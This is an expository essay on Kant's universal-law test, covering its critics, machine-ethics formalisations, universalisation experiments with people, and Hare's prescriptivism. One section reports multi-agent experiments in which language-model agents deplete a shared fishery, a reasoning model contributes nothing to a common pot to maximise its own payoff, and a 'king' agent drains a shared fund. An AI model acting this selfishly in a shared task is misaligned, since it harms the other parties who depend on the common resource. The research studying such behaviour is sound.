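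The same move doesn't help Tom, who might say that his maxim is to make false promises *when lenders will believe them*. If every needy borrower lied whenever a lender would believe him, lenders would have no reason to believe any of them, so the condition would never be met and Tom would never get his money. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) argues more generally that adding suitable conditions doesn't let wicked maxims pass in other cases. It sorts the familiar examples into three groups, each with its own way of restating or retesting the maxim.

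With the toy trains, however, we can test the buying and the refusal to sell separately, because everyone could buy toy trains and everyone could decline to sell the ones they own. If each is permissible, doing both is normally permissible too, unless something links them. For instance, the collector might have got a train cheaply by promising to sell it on. Refusing to sell would then break that promise, and we would have to test that.

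F. H. Bradley pointed out that Kant's test appears to wrongly reject the maxim of helping the poor. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help, so the maxim seems to defeat itself. Korsgaard convincingly answers that the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve their poverty, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose.

### Wicked maxims that pass

False positives are wicked maxims that pass the test, and the usual way to construct one is to make the maxim very specific. Wood's example is a man who will make a lying promise on Tuesday, August 21, to a person named Hildreth Milton Flitcraft. If everyone acted on that maxim, lending would continue much as before.

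We could rule out the name immediately, since a universal description can't contain one, but the maxim fails even if we leave it in. Because the law is public, Flitcraft knows that everyone who needs money on that Tuesday will come to him with a lie, so he won't lend to any of them.

O'Neill's requirement that we test the principle that really guides the agent excludes details added merely to pass the test, as in the case of the left-handed piano tuner, but other details are harder to deal with. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), Herman instead begins by testing a general type of maxim, such as deceiving people whenever it serves one's interests. That maxim fails, which creates a presumption against deception. Someone with a more specific plan must then show that the details of the case answer the objection. Being left-handed doesn't answer it, but the need to save a victim by lying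 to the kidnapper might.

These replies do not cover every false positive, because some do not depend on odd details. On the practical reading, killing out of hatred passes even when the maxim is described plainly and honestly.

### Wood and Parfit on what the formula is for

*The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative* (Bagnoli, 2021) describes the standard view that the formula should give us a procedure for deciding which actions are right or wrong, and reports an "overwhelming consensus" that it doesn't succeed. Allen Wood responds that Kant never meant it as a general decision procedure.

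Twelve years later, Kant set out a system of duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. In a note to his translation of Kant's earlier book, Wood observes that only the duty to help others in that system draws on the idea of universal law. Kant derived the other fifteen ethical duties on Wood's list from the principle that we must treat humanity as an end in itself. Wood concludes that, apart from the duty to help, the formula can only disqualify particular maxims. It can show that Tom's maxim is impermissible without establishing a general duty to keep promises.

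This weakens many of the counterexamples, but it gives up much of what people had hoped to get from the test. The British philosopher Derek Parfit preferred to revise the test. In *On What Matters* (2011) he describes an egoist whose only maxim is to do whatever is best for himself. The egoist can't will this maxim as a universal law. But he also acts on it when he pays his debts to protect his reputation, and it seems absurd to say that paying them is wrong.

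Parfit was also troubled by people who would not be harmed if everyone acted on their maxim. A man who treats women as inferior may be content for all men to do so, since he would not be treated that way himself. Parfit therefore dropped the agent's maxim from the test. On his revised formula, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. The sexist's principle fails because women have strong reasons to reject it. The formula also implies that the egoist does nothing wrong in paying his debts, whatever his motive. The neighbour would find this version easier to use, because she would no longer have to guess at Tom's maxim.

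Parfit's formula depends on a view about which reasons people have, since otherwise we can't tell what they could rationally will. He thought that everyone could rationally will the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, which brings Kant close to a form of consequentialism. Herman objected, in a commentary published in the same work, that a formula for sorting acts by the principles they conform to leaves out the way a person wills, which for Kant is part of what we judge.

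### Why it is not the Golden Rule

Kant added a footnote to the *Groundwork* to stop readers confusing his principle with the Golden Rule. The negative version of that rule tells us not to do to others what we don't want them to do to us, and Kant called it trivial. It contains no duties to oneself. It doesn't require kindness, because many people would gladly agree to go without help if that excused them from giving any. It doesn't even support strict duties to others, since a criminal could use it to argue with the judge about to punish him.

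The remark about kindness shows how the prosperous man could escape the Golden Rule just by saying truthfully that he doesn't want anyone's help. Luke's positive version would require most people to help others, but it would excuse him for the same reason. Kant's test depends instead on what he can will as a law, given that he will have ends and may need other people to achieve them. Similarly, the judge would hate to go to prison, but she can still will that courts punish fraud.

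Kleingeld adds that the Golden Rule tests actions by the preferences of whoever applies it, so a masochist and a misanthrope may get different answers from everyone else. Kant's test applies to maxims and should give everyone the same answer. Timmons suggested that Kleingeld's treatment of the refusal to help looks rather like the Golden Rule. She replied that the man who refuses to help is wrong because the two things he wills contradict each other, not because he dislikes a world without help. The distinction is real, but it depends on accepting that every rational being wills to have help available. Without that premise, the test depends on what the man happens to want, as the Golden Rule does.

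### Making an exception of oneself

Kant says that when we break a duty, we want the opposite of our maxim to remain the law, but allow ourselves an exception, perhaps "only for this once". Kleingeld stresses that this is not contradictory, because the wrongdoer has one maxim for himself and wills a different one for other people. The contradiction appears only when he asks whether he could will the same maxim for everyone, himself included.

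Korsgaard thinks the test handles this kind of wrongdoing best. It helps far less with killing from hatred, or with cases where someone else has already done wrong, as in Kant's claim that one may not lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding. But she doubts that this counts against Kant, because most people are tempted more often by selfishness and small advantages than by murder. A typical example is a student who cheats in an entrance examination. The cheat depends on the other candidates' honesty, because the college would stop using the examination if everyone cheated.

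The tennis player also benefits from other people doing something different, but he doesn't need them to follow a rule he is breaking. If they all gave up church and came to the courts at ten, he could play at noon. Tom has no such alternative. Ruth believed him because most people who borrow from friends intend to pay them back, and his plan requires them to go on doing so.

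## Computer programs that carry out Kant's test

People have tried for some fifty years to write Kant's test in a form that a machine could follow. The philosopher Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation in 1976, and researchers later took up the idea in machine ethics, the field that tries to build computers that take moral considerations into account when they act.

Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, explained that a theory made of rules suits a computer and that Kant's formula offers a procedure for producing the rules. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) suggested that a machine could sort possible actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. The main danger he saw was that the check might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, such as "I will promise and not promise". To find the contradiction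 in "I will borrow money by a false promise", the machine would also need information about how lenders behave. Powers therefore considered adding "buttressing" rules.

A year later, in *Prospects for a Kantian machine* (2006), Powers compared three views of how the test works. On the simplest, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. On the second, it uses common-sense reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, a lender who trusts a borrower might stop trusting him after hearing about his record. On the third, moral deliberation is like revising a set of beliefs so that they fit together.

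### Hooker and Kim's generalisation principle

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) proposed using a version of Kant's test to decide which rules a programmer may put into a machine. (J. N. Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University is not the Brad Hooker who criticised Gert.) They treat the programmer as the moral agent, so they don't need to decide whether a machine can have a maxim of its own. They were reacting to an earlier system that learned its principles from the intuitions of professional ethicists, which they considered no more reliable than anyone else's.

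Their unit is the action plan, a set of reasons together with the act that the agent takes them to justify. A customer wants a new watch, sees that he can get away with stealing one, and steals it. If C stands for his reasons, A for the act and a for the customer, his plan is acceptable only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". To pass the test, the customer must be able to rationally believe that he could have these reasons and steal the watch while everyone with the same reasons also steals. He can't, because the shop would put its watches under glass and he would no longer get away with it. This argument depends on a prediction about what shopkeepers would do. Kleingeld's reading of the false promise does not need such a prediction.

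Hooker and Kim also require the plan to be as general as the agent's real reasoning allows. Their example is an ambulance driver who turns on his siren because heavy traffic will make him late for a meeting with his boss. Those exact circumstances are so rare that nobody would notice if everyone did the same in them. But he would also use the siren if he were late to collect his children, so his real reason is that it's important to be on time. If every ambulance driver acted on that reason, the city would soon stop them from using their sirens for it. This requirement puts O'Neill's answer to the problem of descriptions into formal logic, but a person still has to work out what the driver would do in other situations.

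### Singh's program

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) produced working code that uses Isabelle, a theorem prover (software that helps people find proofs and checks every step). Singh chose Kant partly because Kant's test needs little information. A program that judges acts by their results has to predict more as an act affects more people, whereas a maxim has the same form however many people it affects.

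The program starts from dyadic deontic logic, which can express "A is obligatory in context B" and has rules for how obligations combine. Singh added Kant's formula to this logic as an axiom, in about 100 lines of code. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. A person wills a maxim if she performs the act whenever the circumstances hold, and the maxim is effective if the goal comes about when she wills it and not otherwise. The axiom follows Korsgaard's practical reading of "contradiction" and prohibits any maxim that would be ineffective if everyone willed it.

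Singh compared three systems on eight tests. One requires that obligations never contradict each other, and another that the system can prohibit violent acts as well as broken promises. The basic logic passed none, Kroy's formalisation passed two and Singh's passed all eight. Singh's perfect score is to be expected, because Singh had checked the code against these tests while writing it. None of the tests checks whether the system permits a harmless maxim.

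Singh found that the axiom produced inconsistencies with maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", and so restricted it to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal. Under the printed definition, a maxim is well-formed if "if the circumstances hold, the agent acts" and "if the circumstances hold, the goal comes about" are both false in every possible world. In standard logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Taken literally, then, the definition requires that the circumstances always hold, the agent never performs the act and the goal never comes about. The agent therefore doesn't will the maxim in any world, so there is no world in which everyone wills it. This makes "If everyone willed it, it would be ineffective" true by default, and the axiom prohibits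 every well-formed maxim.

The printed proof that lying is prohibited supports this. Singh reasonably assumes that nobody will believe a statement if everyone lies about it. But the proof never uses that assumption, or even the assumption that the maxim is a lie, so the same steps would also prove that repaying a debt is wrong.

Singh also proves that joking is permissible, since a joke, unlike a lie, can achieve its purpose without anyone believing it. This proof uses neither the assumption about trust nor Kant's formula. A third proof concerns lying to a murderer who hides his intentions, and Singh notes in a code comment that it does not use the common-sense assumptions. Isabelle can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but it cannot guarantee that the definitions capture what their author meant.

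### Olson's logic and the false promise

In April 2026 Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, published the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, which puts cause and effect at the centre of Kant's test. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) works the proofs out by hand and reports no program, though the logic is meant for future machines.

A maxim here is an act done for a purpose. Olson leaves out the circumstances, because people can tailor them to get the verdict they want. In the main example Karli, who is in much the same position as Tom, wants money to travel and considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay it:

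For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) )

Anyone who acts on a maxim performs the act, wills the purpose and, if rational, takes the act to be a cause of the purpose. Two further rules are that nobody wills both something and its opposite, and that whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it.

A mechanical substitution turns the maxim into a universal law. The agent, and anyone or anything else named in the purpose, becomes "every", and whatever is named only in the act becomes "some". Karli's maxim becomes

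∀a₁( Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)) )

or, in English, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when Karli wills both this law and her own maxim, given the background facts. Olson supplies three such facts, which we can call Demand, Belief and Trust:

- **Demand:** at least one other person wills to have travel money.
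- **Belief:** a promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the lender believes it.
- **Trust:** people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By Demand, someone else wants travel money, so in the world she wills, at least one person makes a false promise.
2. By Trust, nobody in that world believes a promise to repay.
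3. By Belief, no promise to repay gets anyone travel money there. Karli's false promise is a kind of promise, so it doesn't get her the money either.
4. Karli also wills her own maxim, so she wills that her false promise does get her the money.
5. She therefore wills that the promise gets her the money and that it doesn't. This is a contradiction, so her maxim is impermissible.

### One liar is enough

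The problem is that Trust makes belief in promises depend on there being no false promisers at all. Suppose Tom has already lied to Ruth, leaving her £400 short. She asks her sister to lend her the fare to visit their mother, and promises to repay it, as she intends to. Because Tom has made a false promise, Trust implies that nobody believes any promise to repay, and Belief then implies that Ruth's promise can't get her the fare. But in acting on her maxim, she assumes that it can. This is the same contradiction as Karli's, so Ruth's honest promise is impermissible. The logic doesn't represent time, so it makes no difference when Tom lied.

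Universalising plays no part in Ruth's case, and Karli's case doesn't need it either. When Karli wills her maxim, she wills that she herself makes a false promise. Nobody then believes promises (by Trust), so hers doesn't work (by Belief). This contradiction arises without imagining that anyone else does the same, so we could delete the universal law and Demand without changing the verdict. The test is supposed to catch people who make exceptions of themselves, but Karli fails it because no lie can ever succeed on these premises.

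Olson recognises part of the problem. Real promising survives occasional lies, and the words "all" and "some" can't express this, so Olson plans to add "few" and "most". This looks like the right fix. If Trust required only that most promises to repay be sincere, Ruth could borrow from her sister, and Karli's lie alone would no longer defeat her plan. The universal law would then contribute to the result, though Demand would have to cover a great many other travellers instead of one.

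### Murder, and helping for the sake of leisure

Olson also turns Korsgaard's argument about the murderous job candidate into a proof, with Karli as the murderer and Jan as her rival. The proof assumes that murder secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer, and that someone else wants the job in Karli's place. The universal law does contribute to this proof, because Karli's maxim doesn't by itself put her in danger. Olson adds that if Karli were a surgeon cutting into a willing patient to save the patient's life, the maxim would pass without an added exception for surgery.

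In the last case, Karli never helps anyone, to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without some help from others, if only as an infant. If everyone followed Karli's maxim, nobody would help her, so she wouldn't be alive to will anything. Olson classifies this as a contradiction in the will.

Olson then derives a duty for Karli to help someone *in order to have time for leisure*. The odd purpose carries over from the impermissible act of not helping, because the definition of "obligatory" makes an act done for a purpose obligatory if leaving it undone for that same purpose is impermissible. The result is awkward, since Kant thought we should help people because their happiness matters, and Olson wants machines to act for the right reasons.

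The problem gets worse if we add the ordinary fact that helping people takes up Karli's time and gives her no leisure. To act on the maxim "help someone for leisure", she would have to assume that helping causes leisure, which contradicts that fact. The maxim is therefore impermissible, but the definition still makes it obligatory.

Another rule treats whatever can't be proved permissible as impermissible. In theory this seldom matters, because a maxim is already permissible when no contradiction follows from it. A working program, though, couldn't always confirm that no contradiction follows, because no method can do this for every case in a logic this rich. If it hadn't found a contradiction, it would at some point have to stop searching and treat the maxim as forbidden. That may be a sensible precaution for a machine about to do something dangerous. But if the program stopped searching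 on both "take an umbrella to stay dry" and "leave the umbrella at home to stay dry", both would be impermissible and, by the definition of "obligatory", also obligatory.

### The work that remains in the premises

These systems automate the middle of Kant's test. Olson's substitution removes the names from a maxim and produces the universal law without anyone exercising judgement, and a theorem prover can search for the contradiction and list the facts it used. Nobody has to enter "lying is wrong", so Olson's claim to have reduced the amount of moral intuition built into the machine is fair to that extent.

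The maxim has to come from outside the program. Olson calls this a sincere limitation and gives the example of describing Karli's murder of Jan as "destroying a collection of cells", which might pass the test. Olson acknowledges that choosing a better description probably still takes moral judgement. Likewise, if someone enters Tom's act as "borrows money from a friend", the description omits his lie, and the program cannot recover it by logic.

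The factual premises also come from outside the program, and the verdict depends on them. Without the premise Trust, Karli's false promise would pass the test, because nothing would connect one person's lies with another person's belief. But Trust as Olson states it also makes honest borrowers fail. A programmer who already knows that false promises are wrong can keep adjusting such a premise until the proof gives that result, and may not notice what else the premise forbids.

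Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use ethical principles to turn each action plan into a "test proposition", then use evidence about the world, perhaps gathered by machine learning, to settle whether it is true. One such proposition is that stealing watches would still be possible if everyone with the same reasons stole them. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, doubted that AI could carry out such a test, since it would have to judge what it is rational to believe and imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan. Language models can now describe such a world on request, so the doubt about imagination is out of date. It is harder to establish whether their forecasts are good enough to base a moral verdict on, because nobody can observe such a world to check them.

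Writing the argument out for a machine helps people check it. Kant could say that lenders would laugh at false promises without specifying how many liars it would take. Olson had to specify a number in Trust, so we can see that the number, one, is wrong.

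## Asking what would happen if everyone did it

When people ask "What if everyone did that?", they usually mean that the result would be bad. If everyone short of money made false promises to get it, friends would stop lending to each other, and honest borrowers would go without. Kant's test looks for a contradiction instead. His borrower fails because his plan can't work in a world where everybody follows it, not because people would be worse off there.

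The two tests can disagree. Killing out of hatred passes Kant's test on some readings, but the result would be terrible if everyone did it. Or suppose that lending between friends did more harm than good, because it kept people in debt and ruined friendships. The world would then be better if false promises put an end to such lending. Kant's objection to Tom would still stand, but anyone who objects because of what would happen if everyone acted like Tom would need another argument.

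### Singer's argument and its limits

The American philosopher Marcus G. Singer gave the best-known statement of the generalisation argument in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961). He argued that if the consequences of everyone doing something would be undesirable, nobody ought to do it without a special justification. For example, if it would be bad for everyone to make false promises, then not everyone may make them. Since moral judgements must be universalisable, it follows that nobody may make false promises unless they can show that their case is different.

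The second step looks suspicious, because if everyone grew food and did nothing else, we would have no houses or doctors, but it doesn't follow that farming is wrong. Singer answered by also considering the opposite case. If nobody grew food, we would starve. He called an argument "invertible" when it would be bad if everyone did something and also bad if no one did, and he held that such an argument proves nothing. The argument against false promises isn't invertible, because it would be no disaster if nobody made them.

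Singer also excluded arguments that depend on an arbitrary detail. If everyone ate dinner at six o'clock, nobody would be driving the buses at six. But the same is true of seven o'clock and every other hour, so the argument would prove that nobody may eat dinner at all. The argument against playing tennis on Sunday morning fails for the same reason.

### Lyons and the lawn

In an imaginary school with 100 pupils, a lawn lies between the gate and the classrooms. Cutting across it saves a pupil one minute. The grass survives unless more than 30 pupils cross in a day. Its death would be as bad for each pupil as losing five minutes. If everyone crosses, the pupils together save 100 minutes but lose the equivalent of 500. If nobody crosses, they only miss a short cut. Singer's argument therefore implies that nobody may cross.

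Nadia arrives at the gate knowing that only ten others will cross the grass today. If we count the consequences of her act alone, crossing saves her a minute and does the grass no harm. But if we ask what would happen if everyone crossed, we get a net loss of 400 minutes, so the two methods seem to disagree.

David Lyons denied that they really do. In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), he argued that if we judge an act by its results, our description of it has to include everything that affects those results. The number of other people crossing affects them, so Nadia's act is crossing the lawn *when fewer than 30 others do*. If everyone did that, pupils would cross until there were 30 of them, and after that nobody else would fit the description. They would save 30 minutes between them and the grass would live. The test now permits Nadia to cross, just as counting the consequences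 of her own act did.

If exactly 30 others cross, Nadia's crossing kills the grass, so her single act is wrong, and "crossing when exactly 30 others do" is wrong for everyone too. Lyons concluded that when acts are fully described, the generalisation test always gives the same verdicts as counting the consequences of single acts, which would make the question about everyone redundant.

Singer had already rejected the excuse that not everyone will do it, because everyone could offer the same excuse. This doesn't answer Lyons's point, since the excuse would be false if everyone acted on it. If 100 pupils cross, none of them can truthfully say that few others are crossing.

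Fairness gives a better one. Nadia can cross without harming the lawn only because 89 other pupils walk round, and many of them would like to save a minute too. Lyons himself thought unfairness explains much of the appeal of "What if everyone did that?" in such cases. Fairness doesn't require everyone to keep off the lawn, which would waste 30 harmless crossings a day. The pupils could take turns, each crossing on three days out of ten.

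Others reply that we should ask about rules people could learn and follow. Pupils hurrying to class can't count how many others have crossed the lawn, and if a school taught them to cross "when few others do", the grass would probably soon die. Rule consequentialists such as Brad Hooker judge acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, taking into account the effort of teaching the rules and the mistakes people make with them. Lyons's argument doesn't apply to this version, because the best rule to teach needn't include every circumstance that affects the result.

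There is also a case in which the equivalence looks doubtful. Suppose 60 others are crossing. The grass will die whatever Nadia does, so her crossing again saves a minute and does no harm. The same is true of each of the other 60, yet the lawn would live if all 61 stayed off. We can conclude that Nadia may cross only if we treat what the other 60 do as a fixed fact, even though each of them faces the same question. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan used cases like this to argue that people can each do the best they can, given what the others are doing, and still produce a worse result together than they could have.

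### Whether people reason this way

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people judge cases like Nadia's as Singer would. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) described 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows nobody else will. In one version, the other 19 aren't interested because they have enough fish. In the second, they would all like to use it but hold back out of concern for the lake.

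Among the 608 participants, 76 per cent of those who read that nobody else was interested in using the hook found it acceptable for John to use it, compared with 44 per cent of those who read that everyone was. John does no harm in either version, so anyone who counts only the consequences of his act should judge the two alike.

To explain this, Levine and colleagues changed the question slightly, from "What if everyone did that?" to "What if everyone *felt free* to do that?" If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but if everyone felt free to become one, most people still wouldn't want to. What matters on this account is *n*, the number of people who would act if they felt free to. The model compares the total welfare if all of them act, U(n), with the total welfare if nobody does, U(0):

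P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β sets the overall leaning towards approval or disapproval. With τ = 2 and β = −1, for example, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance of approval when general permission would do no harm, and 27 per cent when it would lower welfare by one unit. A rival model based only on the effect of John's own act gives 73 per cent in both versions.

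Levine and colleagues also tested whether the participants had merely inferred that the 19 others thought the hook was wrong, and gone along with them. They gave another 250 people a case in which the neighbours refuse the hook out of attachment to traditional fishing and know of no danger to the lake. The neighbours' attitude was the same in both versions of the case, but 51 per cent approved of John's using the hook when more than five users would in fact destroy the fish, and 93 per cent approved when no number of users would do any harm.

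A further experiment bears on Kant's question of whether a plan would defeat itself if everyone adopted it. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil, which would kill the fish if all the fishermen used it too. His plan would still work in that case, because his own business would not suffer. But participants judged him more harshly when many fishermen wanted the oil. They seem to have cared about what would happen to everyone on the lake rather than whether John's plan would defeat itself.

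Many people don't reason this way. When 350 participants judged John's case several times, with different numbers of interested fishermen, 55 per cent approved every time and 18 per cent disapproved every time. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, and their approval fell mainly where the number of interested people reached the danger point, whether that lay between four and seven users or between 10 and 13. A statistical model that included the danger point fitted the judgements better than one that, like an explanation by norms, left it out. But Levine and colleagues fitted the formula itself only to the 27 per cent, so its close match applies only to a minority. The majority who always approved agreed with Lyons's verdict, whatever their reasons.

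The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people learn to universalise only as adults, and usually after training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues recruited 191 children aged four to 11 on Boston Common and told them about Jimmy, who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were less likely to say that taking it was okay if all the other children wanted a stone too but had decided to leave the path intact. The effect was small. Of the children who judged two such stories, 79 per cent gave the same answer to both, 26 children changed their answer in the predicted direction, and 11 in the opposite direction. The effect was no clearer in older children than in younger ones.

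The participants in the fishing experiments read what would happen if many people used the hook. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (2023), Kwon, Tan and colleagues had people work out the consequences for themselves. They showed 49 participants clips from a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue. The 39 maps varied in the number of wells and the amount of room. For each map, a program simulated what would happen if all eight headed straight for the water.

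On one map, the queue-jumper improves matters overall, but participants condemned him. If everyone had done the same, they would have blocked the narrow path to the well. On maps with plenty of room, participants tended to approve, and none of them condemned queue-jumping every time. Asking what would happen if everyone did it may therefore help people decide when they can break a rule, as well as when they need one. A model that combined the simulated result with the actual welfare, harm and inequality correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements, a modest gain over the 0.84 correlation without the simulated result. When participants were analysed individually, the simulated result helped to predict the judgements of 64 per cent of them.

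### Language models at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a similar lake. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same language model fish the lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit.

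If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 are left and the lake fills up again. If each takes 15, only 25 are left. These grow to 50, but the agents would need 75 to take 15 each again, so the lake is empty in the second month. If one agent takes 15 while the others take 10, 45 tons remain and grow to 90. The greedy agent gains five tons at once, and the whole group shares the later loss.

Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tried emptied the lake within a month or two, and did no better with two similar resources, a pasture and a river. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted the full year in just over half of its runs. Piatti and colleagues then told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the shared resource would shrink the next month. Average survival rose by four months, and efficiency, which measures how much of the sustainable catch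 the group took, rose by 24 per cent. These averages leave out one expensive model and two combinations of model and resource that had already survived the full year.

Piatti and colleagues define the "certain amount" as the most the whole group can take, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. But the sentence is useful to an agent only if the figure is that agent's share, 10 tons, since five agents can ruin the lake long before each of them takes 50.

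These results are dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with some of the same models and a few newer ones, using three to five runs for each. The table gives average survival in months.

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
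| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

Five models gained no time. Three already lasted the full year, and the two Llama-2 models emptied the lake in the first month either way.

### What an added sentence can show

In the replication, each GPT-4o agent caught about 71 tons over the year without the sentence, out of a possible 120, and about 116 tons when Curvo and colleagues added it. The agents had been fishing too cautiously without it. A figure for the safe limit would lead them to catch more, but a reminder to consider other people wouldn't obviously do so.

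The added sentence combines a number, a thought about what everyone might do, and a hint that overfishing is the danger. Any of these could explain the longer survival. To separate them, a researcher could tell some agents only that the lake can spare 10 tons for each of them this month, and ask others what would happen if everyone took as much as they were about to take, without giving a number. If the number alone worked as well as the full sentence, the agents had probably just needed the calculation done for them. If the question alone worked, they could evidently work out the consequences themselves once asked.

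Neither result would show that the model universalises without being prompted. Showing that would require runs with no such prompt. A researcher could use Levine and colleagues' method and vary how many other agents would like to take more, while making it clear that none of them will. If an agent's own catch fell as that number rose, this would be some evidence of universalising, and better evidence than a reply that mentions "everyone".

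A model's failure without the sentence is just as hard to interpret. Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up, and kept the mathematics the same. Most of the models then lasted all 12 months without the added sentence, including Llama-2-13B, which the sentence hadn't helped in the lake version. It seems unlikely that they had become better at universalising. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the custom of sharing household chores in training.

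Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, left the sentence out of their GovSim runs because it would give the agents reasoning from outside. They instead gave the agents a template for working out whether a task requires them to act together or to divide something up. In one example, each agent using it arrives at 10 tons. The group's total gain was 400, compared with 207 when the agents used a template for predicting each other's moves. The template is still outside help, though the agents have to work out the number themselves.

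### Reasoning models and newer results

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models that work through a problem at length before answering did not need less help than other models. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

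If seven agents with 20 tokens each put everything into a shared pot, each gets back 32 tokens, whereas if they all keep their tokens, each still has 20. An agent that asks what would happen if everyone kept their tokens therefore has a good reason to contribute. But each token contributed returns only about 0.23 of a token to its giver, so an agent that considers only how its own contribution affects its own payoff will give nothing. Conventional models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini, a reasoning model, explained a contribution of zero by saying that this maximised its own payoff.

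The results for two of the reasoning models each come from a single run. The agents could also choose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, so they weren't always contributing to the same pool. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating the behaviour as evidence of moral reasoning.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a paper on shared energy supplies, concludes from this and related work that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. Stronger reasoning doesn't reliably prevent cooperation either. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four equal agents draw on a shared fund for up to 12 rounds. GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 kept the fund going to the end in all five runs, while o4-mini, another reasoning model, did so in two. However, the temptation to take money was weaker than the temptation to overfish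 GovSim's lake, because the agents also shared whatever they left in the fund. An agent earned one point for taking three dollars and 0.75 points for leaving them.

Borah then made one agent a king, who moved last and could take everything that was left. GPT-5's groups no longer lasted to the end in any run, and o3's did in only two of five. Asking "What if everyone did that?" does little to restrain such a king, because nobody else in the game can do what he does. He would have to use a different test and ask whether he could accept the same treatment if he were a peasant.

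Universalising can also be built into how a program learns, without a sentence telling it to universalise. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) designed a learning algorithm, much simpler than a language model, that keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action. It updates the table only after rounds in which all the agents chose the same action. At the lake, it can therefore learn what it gets when everyone takes 10 tons and when everyone takes 20, but not what it would gain by taking 20 while the others take 10. It then chooses the action with the highest reward when everyone does it. In the GovSim fishery, groups of up to 200 such agents learned to sustain the fish stock with equal catches. But such an agent keeps to its fair share even when others take more, so a few greedy agents can exploit it.

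## Hare's test: would you accept the judgement in every position?

Under R. M. Hare's test, the king would have to imagine being one of the peasants and say whether he still thinks he ought to take the whole fund. Hare thought anyone who uses "ought" in its moral sense has to face this question, because of what the word means.

Hare held that judgements with "ought" are prescriptive as well as universalisable, so accepting one involves accepting an instruction to act. He called this theory universal prescriptivism.

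Hare explained prescriptivity with an example of two hotels, which Gale quotes. A traveller can sincerely agree that one hotel faces the sea and still book the other, since he may not care for the sea. But if he agrees that it is the *better* hotel and books the other at the same price, then in one sense of "better" he didn't mean what he said. Hare thought "ought" works the same way. If Tom agrees that he ought to repay Ruth and has the money, but keeps it, he wasn't sincere.

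Most people know someone who sincerely thinks he ought to repay a debt but doesn't. Hare could excuse some of these cases because, as Oliveira explains in *Fanático moral* (2021), he held that a person must be psychologically as well as physically able to do what he assents to. This excuse fits the compulsive gambler better than it fits Tom. In *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (2019), Daskal cites the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, who knew of nobody besides Hare who tied moral judgement so tightly to action.

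### The chain of debtors

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare adapted a parable from Matthew's gospel. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. Neither debtor has paid, and the law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison. B would like to jail A. The argument then runs as follows:

1. B says, "I ought to put A in prison, because he won't pay me."
2. By universalisability, B must agree that anyone in his position ought to put his debtor in prison.
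3. C is in that position towards B, so C ought to put B in prison.
4. By prescriptivity, B can accept this only if he accepts the instruction "Let C put me in prison."
5. B isn't willing to accept that instruction, so he must give up the judgement he started with.

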